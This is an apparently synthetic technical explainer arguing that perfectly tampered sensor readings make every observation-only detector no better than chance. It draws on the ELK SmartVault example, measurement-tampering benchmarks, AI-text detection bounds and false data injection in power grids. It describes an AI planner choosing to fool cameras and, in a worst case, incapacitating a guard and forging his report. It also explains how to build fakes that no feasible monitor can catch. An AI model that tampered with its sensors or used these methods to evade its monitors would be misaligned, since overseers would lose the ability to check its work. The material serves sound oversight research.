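# Why perfect sensor tampering defeats every detector that looks only at observations

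## The diamond, the cameras and the model that predicts them

Sensor tampering is interference with a measuring instrument, or with the thing it measures, that makes a bad outcome look like a good one. A burglar who tapes a photograph over a security camera tampers with a sensor, and so does a computer program that passes its tests by rewriting them. This matters in artificial intelligence because developers use sensor readings to train and steer many systems. A system rewarded for good readings can get them by doing its job or by tampering.

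*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an example on which much of the later discussion relies. ARC is a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. In the example, a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors, anything a controller can move). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

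The system combines a predictor with a planner. The predictor is a trained model that takes the footage so far and a candidate action sequence, the steps the vault might take next, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. The planner runs the predictor on many candidate sequences, scores each forecast, and carries out the sequence with the best score. To produce the scores, people look at forecast footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. People judge the footage rather than the plans because many of the plans are far too complicated for anyone to follow. For simplicity, the planner can try every sequence by brute force, and the vault acts once and then observes the result. Christiano and colleagues think a more realistic search would change little.

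Some robots now plan this way. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that takes recent camera frames and proposed robot actions and generates the frames that would follow. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, using these forecasts to choose among actions raised the overlap between block and target from 0.635 to 0.772. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) is even closer to the vault example. It uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to rank the forecasts. To refine a grasp, the robot adopts the starting pose whose final forecast frame most clearly looks like success. This is the same selection rule as in the vault, although these robots pick up mugs and stack cubes, tasks that offer little opportunity for tampering.

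That rule scores an action sequence only on its forecast footage, not on whether the diamond is safe. Two sequences with the same forecast therefore get the same score, even if one stops the thief and the other holds a screen in front of the lens while the thief takes the diamond. Tampering can even score higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that locking the doors leads to good-looking footage with probability 0.90, because a skilled thief sometimes gets through, while the screen leads to it with probability 0.99. A planner that maximises the chance of good-looking footage puts up the screen.

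Neither a better predictor nor a longer search fixes this. Zhang and colleagues derive a rough upper bound on how far a chosen action falls short of the best one. The predictor's error and the ranker's error are separate terms in that bound, and neither shrinks as the planner tries more candidates. In the vault, the predictor could forecast both the screen and the footage perfectly, and the ranking would still be badly wrong. Depending on the vault, faking the footage may be harder than guarding the diamond, in which case the planner may never find a fake that works.

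### Three things that people call "the observation"

Discussions of the vault easily go astray over one word. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues split each episode into *before*, *action* and *after*, and train the predictor to estimate p(after | before, action), the probability of the later footage given the earlier footage and the action sequence. People use "observation" loosely for at least three things here:

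- the later footage, which is what the camera actually records once the vault has acted
- the predictor's full input, which is the earlier footage plus the action sequence
- the predicted footage, which is the predictor's forecast of the later footage

The word "observation" is best used only for the sensor record that an overseer sees and judges. This is the footage recorded after an action, or the predicted footage if the action is still being planned.

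The predictor's input can differ even when the footage it predicts is the same. Suppose a thief loosens a ceiling panel at nine o'clock, in view of the camera, and lowers a screen in front of the lens at ten. The footage after ten can match that of a night without tampering pixel for pixel, but the footage from nine cannot. *some hacky elk ideas*, a reply to the ARC report, points out that readings after the tampering can be identical even though earlier readings led the predictor to expect tampering, through signs that people do not know to look for. The action sequence can differ too, because putting up a screen takes different commands from locking the doors, but nobody can read either set of commands for the overseer.

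Predicted footage differs from the footage recorded later whenever the predictor makes mistakes. A predictor trained on few examples of screens might draw them with a smear along one edge that no real camera would record, and a detector could learn to spot the smear. That clue would disappear as the predictor improved. If the predictor is accurate, its forecasts vary in the same way as the real footage, so a detector has the same limits on both.

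| Detector | What it reads | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| A person or classifier watching the recording | Later footage | After the vault acts |
| A person or classifier judging forecasts | Predicted footage | Before the vault acts |
| A check on the plan itself | Earlier footage and action sequence | Before the vault acts |
| A probe | The predictor's internal activations | Before the vault acts |

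Internal activations are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. The top two rows of the table are observation-only detectors, which are learned or hand-written rules whose verdict depends only on the observation and their own random choices. A team of forensic experts with unlimited time counts as an observation-only detector if they get only the tape, and so does a neural network trained on a billion correctly labelled tapes.

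### What makes tampering perfect

An honest observation is one that looks good because the outcome really is good. Tampering is perfect when its observations have exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones. Written out, for every set *A* of possible records,

P(the record is in *A*, given tampering) = P(the record is in *A*, given an honest good-looking outcome).

The set *A* can be anything someone might check for, such as "the diamond is visible in every frame" or "the noise in the last minute repeats the noise in the first".

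This equation covers the whole distribution of tapes, so one convincing tape is not enough to satisfy it. If a moth crosses the lens on two in a hundred untampered nights, the fake must also show a moth on two nights in a hundred, and a fake that shows moths less often fails. A fake can fail even if every picture is flawless. Suppose thieves come only during storms, and the fake accurately shows the lightning through the window. Storms are then more common on tampered nights than on untampered ones, so a detector that simply flags storms will do better than guessing.

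With several sensors, the record is all their readings together. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report (ELK is short for that report's title), describes a collection of cameras in the vault that show consistent views of the diamond from different angles. A tamperer has to reproduce that consistency too. For example, suppose there are two cameras, and on half of all nights a car passing outside makes the diamond glint. Untampered feeds either both show the glint or both don't. If someone fakes each feed separately, adding a glint to each on an independently chosen random half of the nights, each feed on its own has exactly the right distribution, but the two disagree on half of the tampered nights. Because untampered feeds never disagree, comparing the two catches half the tampering with no false alarms.

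Records also extend over time. If a thief picks one honest tape at random and replays it every night, an overseer who checks any single night will find nothing wrong. But an overseer who keeps old tapes can compare two nights and see that they are identical, so the tapes must also look honest as a series.

Follow-up checks also add to the record. An overseer might run an experiment to expose the tampering, but the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the overseer would read the result through sensors, which may also be tampered with. Christiano and colleagues treat a guard who visits the vault and writes a report as another sensor. In their worst case, the AI system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

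Each extra sensor makes perfect tampering harder, perhaps enormously so. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough system may defeat the sensors and they want methods that hold in the worst case. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Someone less worried about the worst case could reasonably trust cameras more. The definition of perfect tampering does not settle this disagreement, since it does not assume that anyone can achieve such tampering in a real building.

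Perfect sensor tampering can be easy in software. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into thousands of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then check whether the vault's greatest shine is right for a diamond, whether its greatest hardness is, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves behind a rock of equal hardness, and the protector's code has already replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements come out positive, just as they do when the diamond is there.

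Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and they call a case with positive measurements and the diamond in place a real positive. If the observation is just the three yes-or-no results, it is identical for every real and fake positive. The tampering is therefore perfect by construction, and a detector can separate the two only by using the program text, which corresponds to the action sequence, or something a model computes from it. In about 15 per cent of the programs in the benchmark's harder training set, however, some measurements are positive and others negative, so the results together already show that something is wrong.

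### Measuring how well a detector works

Detectors need a baseline for normal behavior, which usually comes from a trusted set of examples in which people are confident that no tampering took place. In the vault, these could be nights when a person ran the actuators and understood every step. Roger and colleagues generated 5,000 trusted programs from 29 simple templates that never lead to tampering. They also generated 20,000 untrusted programs from those templates and 76 harder ones, and a tenth of these untrusted programs were unlabeled fake positives. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use "trusted set" more generally, for samples on which a model is known to behave normally. Trusted examples tend to be easy, so a detector that learns from them may flag every complicated plan, whether or not it involves tampering.

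Two rates describe a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The detection rate is the share of tampered cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent but also a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

Most detectors output a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose that over eight nights of good-looking footage, the four untampered nights score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the four tampered nights score 3, 5, 7 and 8. An alarm at 7 or above catches two of the tampered nights with no false alarms. A threshold of 5 catches three but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 3 catches all four but also flags half the untampered nights.

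AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up this trade-off in one number without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random tampered case scores as more suspicious than a random honest one, with ties counting half. The eight nights make sixteen pairs of one tampered and one honest night. The tampered night that scores 3 ranks above two honest nights, the one that scores 5 ranks above three, and the other two rank above all four. The tampered night therefore ranks higher in thirteen pairs, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC well below 0.5 becomes useful if its scores are reversed. Roger and colleagues compute AUROC only on cases where every measurement is positive, so flagging a vault that the cameras already show is empty doesn't raise a detector's AUROC.

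The claim is that perfect tampering makes every observation-only detector no better than a coin toss, regardless of its design or the amount of data behind it. A coin toss has equal detection and false-alarm rates, even if the coin is biased, and an AUROC of 0.5. We need to explain why the observation cannot help, how much of that result holds when a fake is very good but imperfect, and what else could help. The earlier footage and the action sequence may still differ between a guarded diamond and a stolen one, and so may the activations that the predictor computes from them. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that correctly forecasts the tampered footage must in some sense "know" about the tampering. The Alignment Research Center has since proposed checking whether a good-looking forecast comes about for the normal reason.

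## The proof that no test on the observation can work

Every observation-only detector raises the alarm on a record *x* with some probability *f*(*x*) that depends only on *x*. This probability is 0 or 1 if the detector always gives the same verdict on the same record, and it can lie in between if the detector makes random choices. Let *P* be the distribution of records without tampering and *Q* the distribution with tampering. The false-alarm rate is the average of *f* under *P*, and the detection rate is its average under *Q*.

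When tampering is perfect, *P* and *Q* give every set of records the same probability. Pick a level *t* between 0 and 1, and collect all the records for which *f*(*x*) is above *t*. They form a set, so *P* and *Q* give it equal probability. Adding up these probabilities over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the average of *f*, which must therefore be the same for both distributions:

detection rate = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*f* > *t*) dt = ∫₀¹ *P*(*f* > *t*) dt = false-alarm rate.

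For example, suppose a detector raises the alarm with probability 0.8 when a moth crosses the lens and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Moths appear on 2 per cent of honest nights, so a perfect fake also shows them on 2 per cent of tampered nights. The probability of an alarm is therefore 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.4 per cent, on both honest and tampered nights.

Fixing a threshold turns a detector that outputs a suspicion score into a yes-or-no detector, so its true positive rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold. Its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random tampered record scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. The two scores are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be higher.

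Conversely, if tampering is imperfect, the distributions of records with and without it differ, so some set of records is more probable with tampering. A detector that flags only that set has a higher detection rate than false-alarm rate, although the difference may be tiny and the detector hard to find. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the equivalence for a monitor that looks for hidden messages in a model's outputs. Every detector has equal detection and false-alarm rates exactly when the monitor's observations have the same distribution with and without a hidden message.

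### Cleverer detectors and more data

The proof doesn't depend on how the detector computes *f*, so it covers every common design. A density score flags tapes to which a statistical model of honest tapes assigns low probability. Reconstruction error measures how badly a network trained only on honest tapes restores a tape after compressing it. A one-class classifier learns a boundary around trusted examples and flags whatever falls outside. A large model acting as judge may reason at length about the tape before rating it. In each case the verdict depends only on the tape and possibly some random choices, so the detector flags perfect fakes exactly as often as honest tapes.

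A classifier trained on labelled tampering also fails. Its labels carry information from outside the footage, perhaps from someone who checked the vault each morning and wrote down whether the diamond was there. But once training ends, the classifier is a fixed function of the tape. New tapes come from *P* or from *Q*, which are the same, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

The detector might still score perfectly on its training tapes by memorising which were fakes, and a developer who tested it only on those tapes would overestimate how well it works on new ones. With more data than it can memorise, the best it can do is give every tape the same probability of tampering, equal to the share of tampered tapes in the training set. Even a billion labels would only give it an accurate measure of that share.

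The proof requires the detector's random choices to be independent of whether tampering took place. A judge model that can also read the vault's command log is not an observation-only detector, so the proof does not apply to it.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the same result from the overseer's side. Let π be the share of good-looking records that come from tampering, and let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities of the record *x* on honest and tampered nights (or the probability densities, for continuous readings). After seeing *x*, the overseer should believe that tampering took place with probability

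π *q*(*x*) / (π *q*(*x*) + (1 − π) *p*(*x*)).

If *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*), the two terms cancel and leave π, the overseer's belief before watching the tape. This holds for every tape, however odd. A tape showing six moths is rare, but equally rare on honest and tampered nights.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases involve perfect tampering, and a detector flags 5 per cent of tampered and untampered cases alike. It flags 5 tampered cases and 495 untampered ones. One in a hundred flagged cases is therefore tampered, the same proportion as among all cases, so an overseer who inspects the 500 flagged vaults would do as well choosing 500 at random.

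*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through similar numbers for a detector of AI-written essays, where the text does contain evidence of who wrote it. An AI wrote 1 per cent of the 10,000 essays, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the human essays. It also produces 495 false alarms, but it catches 95 AI essays. A flag therefore raises the probability of AI authorship from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent, which is useful but far from proof, whereas a flag under perfect tampering leaves the probability of tampering at 1 per cent.

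The footage also can't be used to estimate π. A planner that prefers the screen to the locks puts up the screen every time, so every good-looking tape is fake. If the fakes are perfect, the tapes look the same as they would in a well-guarded vault. An overseer has to estimate π from other evidence, such as how hard the cameras are to fool or what somebody found when they last checked the diamond by hand.

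### Near-perfect fakes

Total variation distance measures how far a fake falls short of perfect. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of records. Call it *d*. A detector without random choices flags some set *A*, so its detection rate is *Q*(*A*) and its false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*), and these differ by at most *d*. Random choices cannot widen the gap, because the integrals above then average over many sets, each with a gap of at most *d*. Hence

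detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, a detector that flags 5 per cent of honest cases catches at most 15 per cent of tampered ones. In the example of 10,000 cases, it catches at most 15 of the 100 tampered cases and still raises 495 false alarms.

The limit on AUROC follows from a picture. Plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under this curve in a square with sides of length 1. The curve cannot go above a line that runs parallel to the diagonal and *d* above it. The part of the square above that line is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides have length 1 − *d*, so its area is (1 − *d*)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

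AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2 = 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

This bound is 0.5 at *d* = 0 and 0.595 at *d* = 0.1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* by integrating the same inequality, for detectors that try to separate AI-written text from human text. An AUROC of 0.9 requires *d* to be at least about 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that catching over 90 per cent of AI text while flagging under 1 per cent of human text requires a distance of at least 0.89.

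For some fakes, a detector can reach the bound exactly. For example, suppose a gauge shows each whole number from 1 to 10 equally often on nights without tampering, and the fake shows each number from 2 to 11 equally often. Here *d* is 0.1, because the two distributions differ most on the reading 11, which has probability 0.1 under tampering and 0 otherwise. Treating higher readings as more suspicious gives an AUROC of exactly 0.595, which equals the bound. For most pairs of distributions, even the best detector falls somewhat short of the bound.

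The best detector ranks records by the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). If honest and tampered cases are equally common and the detector raises the alarm whenever the ratio is above 1, its average error is (1 − *d*)/2. Schnell stresses that no algorithm can do better. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) derives the same limit for detecting hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. Practical detectors do worse because computing the ratio requires knowing both distributions, and nobody knows them for real camera footage.

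A better forger can shrink *d*. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that the distance fell as the models grew. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the distance directly, so they first sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This sorting can only hide differences, so the estimates are better evidence of the trend than of any particular value of *d*.

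A tamperer can also start from a genuine reading and alter it. In *Can we spot a fake?* (2024), an adversary sees the true data, a list of numbers, and adds a small change that depends on those numbers. If the permitted changes are below a certain size, the adversary has a strategy that gives every test either a false-alarm rate or a miss rate of nearly 50 per cent or higher.

### Fakes that match only some honest cases

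A fake can be hard to catch without false alarms even when *d* is large, because it may closely match one kind of honest night and no other. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives an example with essays. Suppose the writing of 10 per cent of students is within a distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays must flag at least 75 per cent of what those students write. That is 7.5 per cent of all honest essays, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. The 10 per cent and the 0.05 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real university.

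The same arithmetic applies to a vault where a tenth of honest nights are stormy and the fake always looks like a storm. The distance between all honest nights and the fakes is then large, because most honest nights have no storm. A detector can catch most of the fakes, but only by raising the alarm on most real storms.

A detector may fail because it ignores evidence in the record, so its failure does not show that the fake is near-perfect. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) describes failures of this kind. AI agents wrote programs to carry out tasks, along with checks meant to raise an alarm when a program stopped working. After changes to the environment, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52 per cent of failures in the arcade game Seaquest. A general monitor built from records of 20 normal runs of each program missed 5 per cent of the same failures.

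The drawback was that the monitor also raised alarms in 69 per cent of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. Even so, the records clearly held evidence that the agents' own checks did not use. Cao and colleagues found that adding 32 checks on other relations in the records removed most of the misses, even when the relations were picked at random. A developer who gets a poor AUROC should try other detectors on the same record before attributing the result to the theorem.

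### Repeated readings

The bound from Sadasivan and colleagues limits what a detector can learn from one record, especially when *d* is small. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detectors often have many records. A social media account suspected of being a bot may have thousands of posts, and a detector can judge them together. The bound then depends on the distance between whole collections of posts. If the posts are independent samples from the same source and *d* is above 0, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed on the order of 1/*d*², times a factor that rises slowly with the desired AUROC.

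Suppose honest sensor readings follow a Gaussian distribution, and fake readings follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.1 standard deviations. For one reading, *d* is about 0.04 and the best AUROC is about 0.53. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the noise by √*n* but doesn't change the shift, so the AUROC becomes Φ(0.1 × √(*n*/2)), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.

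| Independent readings | AUROC with the shift | Detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms | AUROC with an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.3% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% | 0.5 |

The last column is constant because if single readings have equal distributions, so do independent collections of them of any size. Taking more readings helps only when the distributions already differ. The table also shows that AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. At 1,000 readings the AUROC is 0.99, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent still misses a fifth of the fakes.

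The number of readings needed depends on the kind of mistake as well as its size. The fake gauge that shows 2 to 11 can be detected quickly, because an honest gauge never shows an 11 and ten fake readings have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. Whatever the kind of mistake, *N* independent readings raise the distance at most *N*-fold, a limit the backdoor study uses in its proof. If a tamperer reduces *d* to one in a million, an overseer needs at least 500,000 readings before the combined distance can reach 0.5.

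All of this assumes independent samples, and Sadasivan and colleagues object that real samples often aren't independent. Sentences in one document are related, and a teacher cannot ask a student for a hundred essays on the same assignment. Sensor readings can also be dependent. Suppose half the variance of the sensor above comes from a drift that changes from night to night but is the same for every reading within a night. Then 1,000 readings from one night raise the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.54, because averaging cannot remove the drift. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and show that stronger dependence increases the number of samples required.

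Repeated readings also help only if they are all honest or all fake. If 10 nights in 1,000 involve tampering, the average over all 1,000 shifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation, and an overseer who uses that average to tell the period from an untampered one gets an AUROC of about 0.51. Unlike a bot that posts every day, a thief needs to take the diamond only once. Repeated readings do help if the tamperer has to keep up the fake for months afterwards.

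Schnell sees no contradiction between the two 2023 results, and that seems right. One is about making two distributions more alike, and the other is about how well a detector can use whatever difference remains. The practical disagreement is over how many independent samples a detector can expect, and that number differs between a Twitter account, a student and a vault.

### The whole record has to match

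The theorem applies to the entire record, and a tamperer who matches each part separately may still be far from a perfect fake. In the earlier example of the passing car, the distance was 0 for either camera alone but 0.5 for the pair. At a distance of 0.5, a detector with no false alarms can catch at most half the fakes.

Cameras usually agree only roughly. Suppose two cameras each report the brightness of the room, both readings follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9 on honest nights. A tamperer reproduces each camera's distribution perfectly but generates the two readings independently. Neither camera alone gives an AUROC above 0.5. But the gap between the readings is typically about 1.4 on tampered nights and 0.45 on honest ones, so ranking nights by the size of the gap gives an AUROC of about 0.8. Copying one feed to both cameras would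 be even easier to detect, because honest cameras each have their own noise and never agree exactly.

Something similar happens with text. Chakraborty and colleagues compared human passages with passages from GPT-2 and estimated that the best possible detector would have an AUROC of 0.58 using single words and 0.97 using six-word sequences. GPT-2 used words about as often as people did but combined them differently. Some of the rise in AUROC probably comes from the small sample. With 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences occur in only one of the two sets, and would even if the same person had written both. Tests with actual detectors are stronger evidence, because their AUROC on new text rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer or more numerous.

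An overseer may also decide what to check next based on the last result. Schnell handles this by treating the complete exchange of questions and answers as the observation. Each strategy for choosing questions produces its own pair of distributions, and the overseer can choose the strategy that makes the distance between them largest. To be safe from such an overseer, a tamperer has to match the honest distribution under every strategy the overseer might use. This is far harder than faking one fixed tape, although some physical systems make exact matching possible.

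Adding a sensor likewise creates a new observation with a new distance, and the old fake may fail badly against it. The theorem puts no limit on better sensors and does not cover detectors that read the action sequence or the predictor's internal activations.

### Fakes that no feasible test can catch

Total variation distance accounts for every possible test, including tests that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A fake can therefore have a large *d* and still pass every test that anyone could finish.

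Suppose honest footage contains a million bits of truly random camera noise. A tamperer makes the noise in the fake with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. With a 256-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ strings, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of honest noise. The total variation distance between honest and fake noise is therefore almost 1. A detector could catch every fake with almost no false alarms by checking whether any seed produces the noise in the footage, but it would have to search about 10⁷⁷ seeds.

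Cryptographers call such distributions computationally indistinguishable. The definition uses two families of distributions, *X*ₖ and *Y*ₖ, where *k* is a measure of size such as the length of the seed. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *D* whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*, the gap

|P(*D* raises the alarm on *X*ₖ) − P(*D* raises the alarm on *Y*ₖ)|

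shrinks faster than 1/*k*ᶜ for every constant *c*. A version for a single pair of distributions sets a computing budget and a maximum gap, and requires that no test within the budget exceeds the gap.

*Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) gives this definition alongside the statistical one, which holds even against algorithms with unlimited computing power. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) explains that extremely close distributions are always computationally indistinguishable, but that some distributions that are far apart are too. A tamperer who cannot produce a perfect fake may therefore still be able to produce one that works just as well against any real detector.

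Whether this is possible depends on whether one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Goldreich (1990) showed how to turn any two distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable into a pseudorandom generator, provided a computer can sample from both efficiently. So such pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography*, a survey, states the equivalent condition that one-way functions exist. The tamperer therefore relies on the same assumption as most of modern cryptography.

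AI companies may even want outputs of this kind. An undetectable watermark changes a model's output so that someone with a secret key can recognise it, but telling it from ordinary output without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, notes that only this computational form of undetectability is achievable. A watermark that left the output distribution exactly unchanged would be undetectable even with the key.

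Sadasivan and colleagues adapt the AUROC bound to polynomial-time tests by replacing *d* with a computational total variation distance, which is the largest gap that any such test can achieve. They needed this change because language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, so in principle their output differs enormously from human text. The ordinary distance would then be close to 1, and the original bound would permit perfect detection. The computational distance exceeds the distance for a truly random model by only a negligible amount, so for any practical detector the bound is almost the same as it would be for a truly random model.

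Fakes of this kind take deliberate design, since nothing guarantees that an ordinary image generator's mistakes are infeasible to find. They are also less durable than perfect fakes, which never become easier to detect from the tapes. If the seed leaks ten years later, anyone who kept the tapes can identify the imperfect fakes in seconds.

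## When physical sensors can be faked without trace

The proof assumes perfect tampering. Whether it is possible in a real plant depends on the plant's physics and on which sensors an attacker can reach. Control engineers have answered much of this question for power grids, water networks and similar systems. They describe a plant with equations, so they can calculate exactly which false readings can be detected with those equations.

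### Readings that fit a false state

The control room of a power grid does not measure everything it needs to know. It collects meter readings and computes from them the quantities that describe the whole grid, a step called state estimation. With *m* readings in a list *z* and *n* unknown quantities in a list *x*, the usual simplified model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *H* is a known matrix that depends on the layout of the grid, and *e* is random meter error. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so no *x* fits all the readings exactly. The control room picks the estimate that fits best and raises an alarm if the misfit is above a threshold. A broken meter usually sets off the alarm because its readings are inconsistent with those of its neighbours.

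Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check has a blind spot. Suppose a faker picks any list of errors *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings:

*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*.

An untampered grid in the state *x* + *c* would give exactly the same readings as the tampered one, with the same meter errors. The tampering shifts the estimate by *c* but leaves the misfit unchanged, however large *c* is.

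Three meters are enough to show this. They measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ without error, and without tampering, they read (2, 3, 5).

| Readings | Best fit for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 5), honest | 2 and 3 | none |
| (3, 3, 5), false | 2⅔ and 2⅔ | ⅓ at every meter |
| (3, 3, 6), false | 3 and 3 | none |
| (3, 2, 5), false | 3 and 2 | none |
| (2, 4, 6), false | 2 and 4 | none |

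Protecting a single meter does not stop the readings from being faked without trace. If the faker cannot change the third meter, they can still report (3, 2, 5). If the first is protected, they can report (2, 4, 6), and if the second is protected, (3, 3, 6). But any two meters determine both unknowns, so once two are protected, only one value fits for the third.

Liu and colleagues proved that a faker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always find a false signal that leaves no extra misfit. That is two meters in the example and 824 in a standard simulated grid with 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns. Far fewer can be enough, because each meter in a grid depends on only a few of the unknowns, so most entries of *Hc* can be zero. In most cases Liu and colleagues needed only 10 meters to shift one chosen unknown by a chosen amount.

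The defence follows from the same algebra. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that these fakes can be detected if and only if the protected readings are enough on their own to determine every unknown. The paper calls such a set of readings basic measurements.

In a longer version of their paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that to fake readings without detection, an attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and faults, and must gain access to meters in guarded places. Real grids also depart from the linear model, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

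Knowing what is normal also gives an operator reason to suspect a false reading that turns up too often, like the storms in the vault example, even if it fits *some* honest state. If (3, 3, 6) implies a demand that occurs on the grid once a decade, the faker cannot safely show it every night.

### Checking the readings over time

State estimation looks at one moment. A detector that also knows how the plant changes can check whether each reading follows from earlier ones.

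Suppose a tank loses half its contents every hour and the true levels are 8, 4 and 2. If someone fakes the readings by adding 1 to each, the sensor shows 9, 5 and 3. Each reading is possible on its own, but a tank that halves every hour can't go from 9 to 5. Adding 4, 2 and 1 instead gives 12, 6 and 3, which is what an untampered sensor would show for a tank that started at 12.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this into a general rule for linear plants without noise. Let *y*(*x*, *u*, *t*) be the reading at time *t* when the plant starts in state *x* and the attacker applies the signal *u*, which may alter the plant, the sensors or both. The attack is undetectable if and only if there are starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that

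*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*.

An attack is undetectable when the readings equal those of some run without an attack. Because the plant is linear, this happens exactly when a change in the starting state can cancel the attack's effect on the readings at all times. Control engineers call motion hidden in this way the plant's zero dynamics, and a plant without zero dynamics has no undetectable attacks.

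A single protected sensor can be far more useful when its readings are tracked over time. You can't calculate a car's speed from one trusted position reading, but you can from two taken a second apart. In a simulated grid of 14 junctions used by Pasqualetti and colleagues, corrupting four meters is enough to evade a check that looks at each moment separately. If one angle that describes the grid's state is measured exactly and protected, a check over time exposes every attack on the other meters, no matter how many of them the faker controls. This works because the whole state can be reconstructed from the history of that one reading and compared with the other meters.

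This relies on an exact model and continuous data. In *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo explain that control rooms long used checks that looked at a single moment because their communication links were too slow to follow rapid changes and accurate models of those changes were hard to obtain. They think newer meters and better modelling have removed both obstacles.

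Knowing the plant's starting state also helps. If the overseer filled the tank and knows that it held 8, the readings 12, 6 and 3 must be false. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) studies detectors that have this kind of knowledge, which does not come from a sensor and which the attacker cannot alter. Its example is a remotely controlled vehicle, whose speed must be zero before anyone switches it on. An attack on such a system is undetectable only if the false starting state it implies agrees with what the detector knows about the real one.

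Some attacks are undetectable even when the overseer knows the exact starting state. Suppose a thief siphons 2 units from the tank during the first hour, so that the true levels are 8, 2 and 1, and adds 0, 2 and 1 to the readings. The overseer sees 8, 4 and 2, as expected. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the starting state known, an attack is undetectable only if its total effect on the readings is zero, as it is here.

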